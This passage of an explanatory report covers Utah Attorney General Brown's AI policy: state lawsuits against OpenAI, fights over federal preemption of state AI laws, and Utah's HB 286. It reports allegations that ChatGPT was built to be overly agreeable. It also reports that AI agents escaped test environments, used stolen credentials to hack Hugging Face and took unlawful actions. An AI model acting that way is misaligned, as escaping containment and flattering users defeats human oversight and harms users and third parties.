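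The partners may also become defendants. OpenAI supplies the technology behind My AI but is not a defendant in Utah's case against Snap. If the evidence in that case pointed to wrongdoing by OpenAI, Brown would have to decide whether to investigate a company he had publicly welcomed as a partner. The same concern would apply to the Alliance if AI companies help fund it.

This doesn't make cooperation improper, since regulators often talk to the companies they police. Brown could reduce the risk by publishing the task force's membership, the companies' role and any draft safeguards, and by stating that partners get no protection from lawsuits.

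### Eight states sue OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more. They also say ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

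The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. These demands go well beyond the December letter. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and would keep cooperating with the states on AI policy.

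The eight attorneys general coordinated their cases but filed separately so that local juries could hear them, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP. All except Arizona's Kris Mayes are Republicans. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

Utah was not among the eight, and Brown has made no known public comment on the lawsuits. He could have brought a similar case under Utah law. Most of the claims rest on consumer protection law, and Montana also accuses OpenAI of violating the state's privacy law by collecting minors' data and precise locations without consent. Utah has made similar consumer protection and privacy claims against Snap.

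Neither Brown nor Jackson joined the eight, but that does not show that the partnership held Brown back. About 40 other states had not sued OpenAI by then either, and Utah already had a chatbot case to pursue. Brown could still sue.

All of the eight but Kansas had signed at least one of the two chatbot letters before suing, and West Virginia had helped lead the December letter. It is hard to judge whether the letters changed anything at OpenAI, because the company was also facing private lawsuits and bad publicity when it introduced new protections.

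The cases are a better test of the task force's promise to act early. Some of the alleged harms to ChatGPT users happened before the task force existed, so it could not have prevented them. But the states also accuse OpenAI of failing to secure its test environments and of hiding the resulting hacking by AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan links these claims to recent security incidents, which came after OpenAI had become a partner. If the partnership gives attorneys general early information, they should have heard about incidents like these. Neither Brown nor Jackson is known to have said whether the attorneys general did.

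## Why does Brown oppose a federal ban on state AI laws?

Brown has made no known statement of his own about a federal ban, so his known reasons come from two letters to Congress that he signed with other attorneys general in 2025. The attorneys general argued that states were already protecting people from AI scams, deepfakes and harmful chatbots, and that a federal ban would stop states from doing so. Congress dropped both proposals for a ban, but in December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. Two months later, the White House opposed an AI bill in Utah's legislature.

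When federal law overrides state law, lawyers call it preemption. Congress can preempt a state law by passing a federal law that conflicts with it, or by barring states from regulating a subject at all.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added an AI moratorium to a budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Forty attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to reject it. Vermont, Colorado, Tennessee and New Hampshire led the effort and Utah joined, according to VermontBiz's *AG Clark leads bipartisan letter to Congress opposing amendment*. The attorneys general objected that the bill would block state laws on matters such as deepfakes and undisclosed chatbots without setting any federal rules to replace them.

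Utah's law on mental health chatbots took effect that same month, and under the moratorium the state might not have been able to enforce it until 2035. Brown's case against Snap, which he filed in June, was probably safer because it relies on general consumer laws. But the moratorium would have given Snap another argument for dismissing the claims about My AI.

Margaret Busse, who runs Utah's Department of Commerce, suggested that Congress copy Utah's AI office instead of imposing a moratorium, according to KSL NewsRadio. The office watches how companies use AI before the state decides what to regulate.

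In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment that removed the moratorium from the bill.

### The defense bill

The idea returned in November with Trump's support. He wrote on November 18 that "overregulation by the States" was threatening economic growth and called for "one Federal Standard", as quoted in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). House Republicans were considering adding a similar ban to the defense bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year.

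On November 25, 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders. Utah signed again, and this time Brown helped lead the effort with New York's Letitia James and the attorneys general of North Carolina and New Hampshire, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Both chairs of the AI Task Force were among the leaders. Less than two weeks earlier, they had launched it with OpenAI, which wanted a national standard.

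The attorneys general accepted that AI could improve health care, public safety and education. They listed the kinds of state law that a ban would put at risk, according to the National Association of Attorneys General:

- bans on AI-generated explicit material and on deceiving voters or consumers;
- protection for renters against landlords who set rents by algorithm;
- limits on spam calls and texts;
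- duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI;
- protection against fake endorsements that use someone's identity.

They added that most of the 20 states with broad privacy laws let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions. Utah's Consumer Privacy Act doesn't give people that right, but Utah law does require disclosures of the kind on the list. The attorneys general wanted Congress to work with the states on federal rules instead of imposing a ban.

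Six of the 40 who had signed in May did not sign in November, and two others joined. Five of the six were Republicans, from Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia. Their reasons may have had nothing to do with Trump, but opposing the ban had become more awkward for a Republican. Brown nevertheless went from signing to leading, which is the best evidence that he cares about the issue.

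The final defense law did not include the ban, according to The National Law Review.

### The case for a single national standard

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has argued that 50 different sets of state rules would be especially hard on small startups, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, which criticizes him. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have also asked for national standards.

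Differing state laws do impose a real cost on small companies. Suppose a five-person company sells a chatbot nationwide. It has to find out which states require a notice that the chatbot is AI, when the notice must appear and how often to repeat it. Even within Utah, the answer depends on whether the product counts as a mental health chatbot. The legal research costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a hundred million, so it takes a much larger share of a small company's budget.

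A company could follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, but then that state's legislature would be deciding for people who cannot vote in its elections. This matters most for rules on building AI models, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and making a separate version for each state would be expensive. Colorado has a law against AI discrimination in housing, employment and education, and California requires major developers to explain how they would limit catastrophic risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Kirk Cullimore, the Republican who sponsored Utah's AI statutes, has complained that such states are "imposing values that don't necessarily represent all Americans".

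The attorneys general replied that a broad ban would keep states from responding quickly to new risks. They also said that a federal standard would solve the problem of 50 sets of rules, but that the moratorium would have removed state rules without putting a federal standard in their place.

The argument about interstate trade is also weaker for laws like Utah's. A chatbot can show a notice only to users in Utah, much as online shops already charge different sales taxes by state. Companies that sell nationwide have long had to obey each state's consumer laws.

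Some opponents of the moratorium would accept preemption if it came with strong federal rules. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE* that preemption would be appropriate if the federal law were "robust and protective" and state attorneys general could enforce it. Brown is not known to have said whether he would accept preemption on those terms.

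### Trump's executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order on AI that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, since a president cannot cancel a state law by order. PYMNTS reported that a draft of the order described such laws as unconstitutional interference in interstate commerce.

That argument has a serious legal basis, since courts can strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily. But such challenges are hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected one against California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

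According to *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations* (Cabrera, 2025), Trump also asked for recommendations for a federal law that would not preempt state laws on child safety, data centers or state governments' own use of AI. The child safety exception seems to cover much of what Brown has worked on, but it applies only to the recommendations and does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

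### Other Utah Republicans

Brown's position is common among Utah Republicans. Twelve Republican legislators signed a letter against the defense bill provision, warning that it could "nullify a wide range of laws", according to the Daily Herald. Governor Spencer Cox said days later that the federal government should not interfere with states' efforts to set limits on AI. He did not think the government should tell companies how to develop the technology.

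Utah leaders were less united on Trump's order. Representative Doug Fiefia called it "an overreaching act" and objected that it threatened states' funding without providing a federal standard, which he wanted Congress to set. Cullimore thought Trump was mainly targeting California, Colorado and New York. He said the order's exceptions had seriously reduced his concerns, though he disliked presidents legislating by executive order. Cox wanted an order "focused on human flourishing" instead. Cabrera does not quote Brown, and no comment by Brown on the order is known.

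Brown's predecessor, Sean Reyes, opposed Joe Biden's 2023 AI order, which required some AI developers to test their models and report to the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act. Reyes led 20 states in objecting that the Act lets a president order the production of military supplies but not supervise AI development. They wanted the matter decided by Congress, "not by executive fiat", according to the Utah Attorney General's Office. They also feared that officials would use AI rules to suppress speech they considered disinformation.

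Reyes was resisting federal regulation, while Brown has resisted a federal ban on state regulation. Both positions limit the federal government's power over AI. Reyes's point about presidents bypassing Congress would also apply to parts of Trump's order, but there is no sign that Brown has made that argument.

### HB 286

The White House soon tested Utah's willingness to regulate AI on its own. Fiefia's HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, would have required developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to publish risk assessments and child protection plans and to report safety incidents to Utah's AI office. The bill would also have protected employees who raised safety concerns and set fines of up to $3 million, according to Deseret News (2026).

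On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's legislative leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's "AI Agenda", but gives no legal argument and doesn't name a clause it objects to. Officials had also been privately pressing Fiefia to drop the bill. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the story.

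Among the bill's supporters, parents of children who had died or been harmed after extended use of AI-driven platforms asked state leaders to reconsider, and campaigners put up billboards attacking Sacks. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). A January poll had found that more than 90% of Utah voters supported every part of the bill.

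Utah House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which put it on hold, and it never got a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

White House pressure may not have been the only reason HB 286 failed. House Speaker Mike Schultz said the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" and that lawmakers needed more time, though he also said he understood the administration's concerns. Cullimore objected that the bill would shape the technology itself, whereas Utah had previously regulated particular uses of AI. He had made the same distinction in December, before the memo, so he probably didn't invent the objection to please the White House. The legislature's leaders backed Fiefia's narrower chatbot bill, HB 438, but it also failed.

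The usual argument that state AI laws burden small startups hardly applied to HB 286, which covered only the makers of the most advanced models. The argument about interstate effects was stronger, because California already required safety plans from major developers and Utah would have added a second set of duties for largely the same companies. But most of Utah's duties were to publish or report information, which costs much less than changing a model for one state.

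Brown does not appear to have commented publicly on HB 286 either. His own AI work is mostly of the kind Cullimore accepts, since the Snap case and the chatbot letters concern products that people use. Brown could therefore oppose a federal ban on state AI laws without supporting HB 286.

Florida, another Republican state, faced pressure too. An AI bill of rights backed by its governor, Ron DeSantis, also stalled after reported opposition from the administration, according to Pluribus News.

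### The September 2026 letter

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their agents had also reached the open internet and taken dangerous and unlawful actions.

These incidents changed what many attorneys general wanted from Congress. In a letter dated September 23, 26 of them asked it to regulate advanced AI immediately. They blamed the agents' behavior on training that rewards models for reaching goals and penalizes failure, which can teach a model to take reckless shortcuts. Their demands appear in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026):

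- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts;
- government-led responses to incidents, with public findings;
- safety decisions by experienced people who are free from pressure to maximize profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence (AI far more capable than people);
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

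Jackson signed the letter, but Utah is not on the list of signers, and Brown has given no known reason. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reports that James again led the group, which included one Republican. Brown's absence does not show that he changed his mind about preemption, because it was only one of several subjects in the letter.

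Cox had made a similar appeal on September 14, asking Congress for "a consistent national framework" for the most advanced AI, with mandatory incident reports, independent evaluations and protection for whistleblowers, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. Some of these proposals closely resembled HB 286. Trump called such concerns a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Gehrke (2026), in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*.

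### What Congress is now offering

In 2026, members of Congress began to pair preemption with federal rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

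That draft would threaten Brown's work much less than the original moratorium would have. A state law that requires a therapy chatbot to identify itself does not obviously target model development, though companies might argue that it does if they had to retrain the model to comply. The draft would be a much greater threat to a bill like HB 286.

Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The effect on Utah would depend largely on whether the final text left consumer protection laws in place and let attorneys general enforce the new federal duty.

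Neither draft is known to have become law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump could still veto such a standard.
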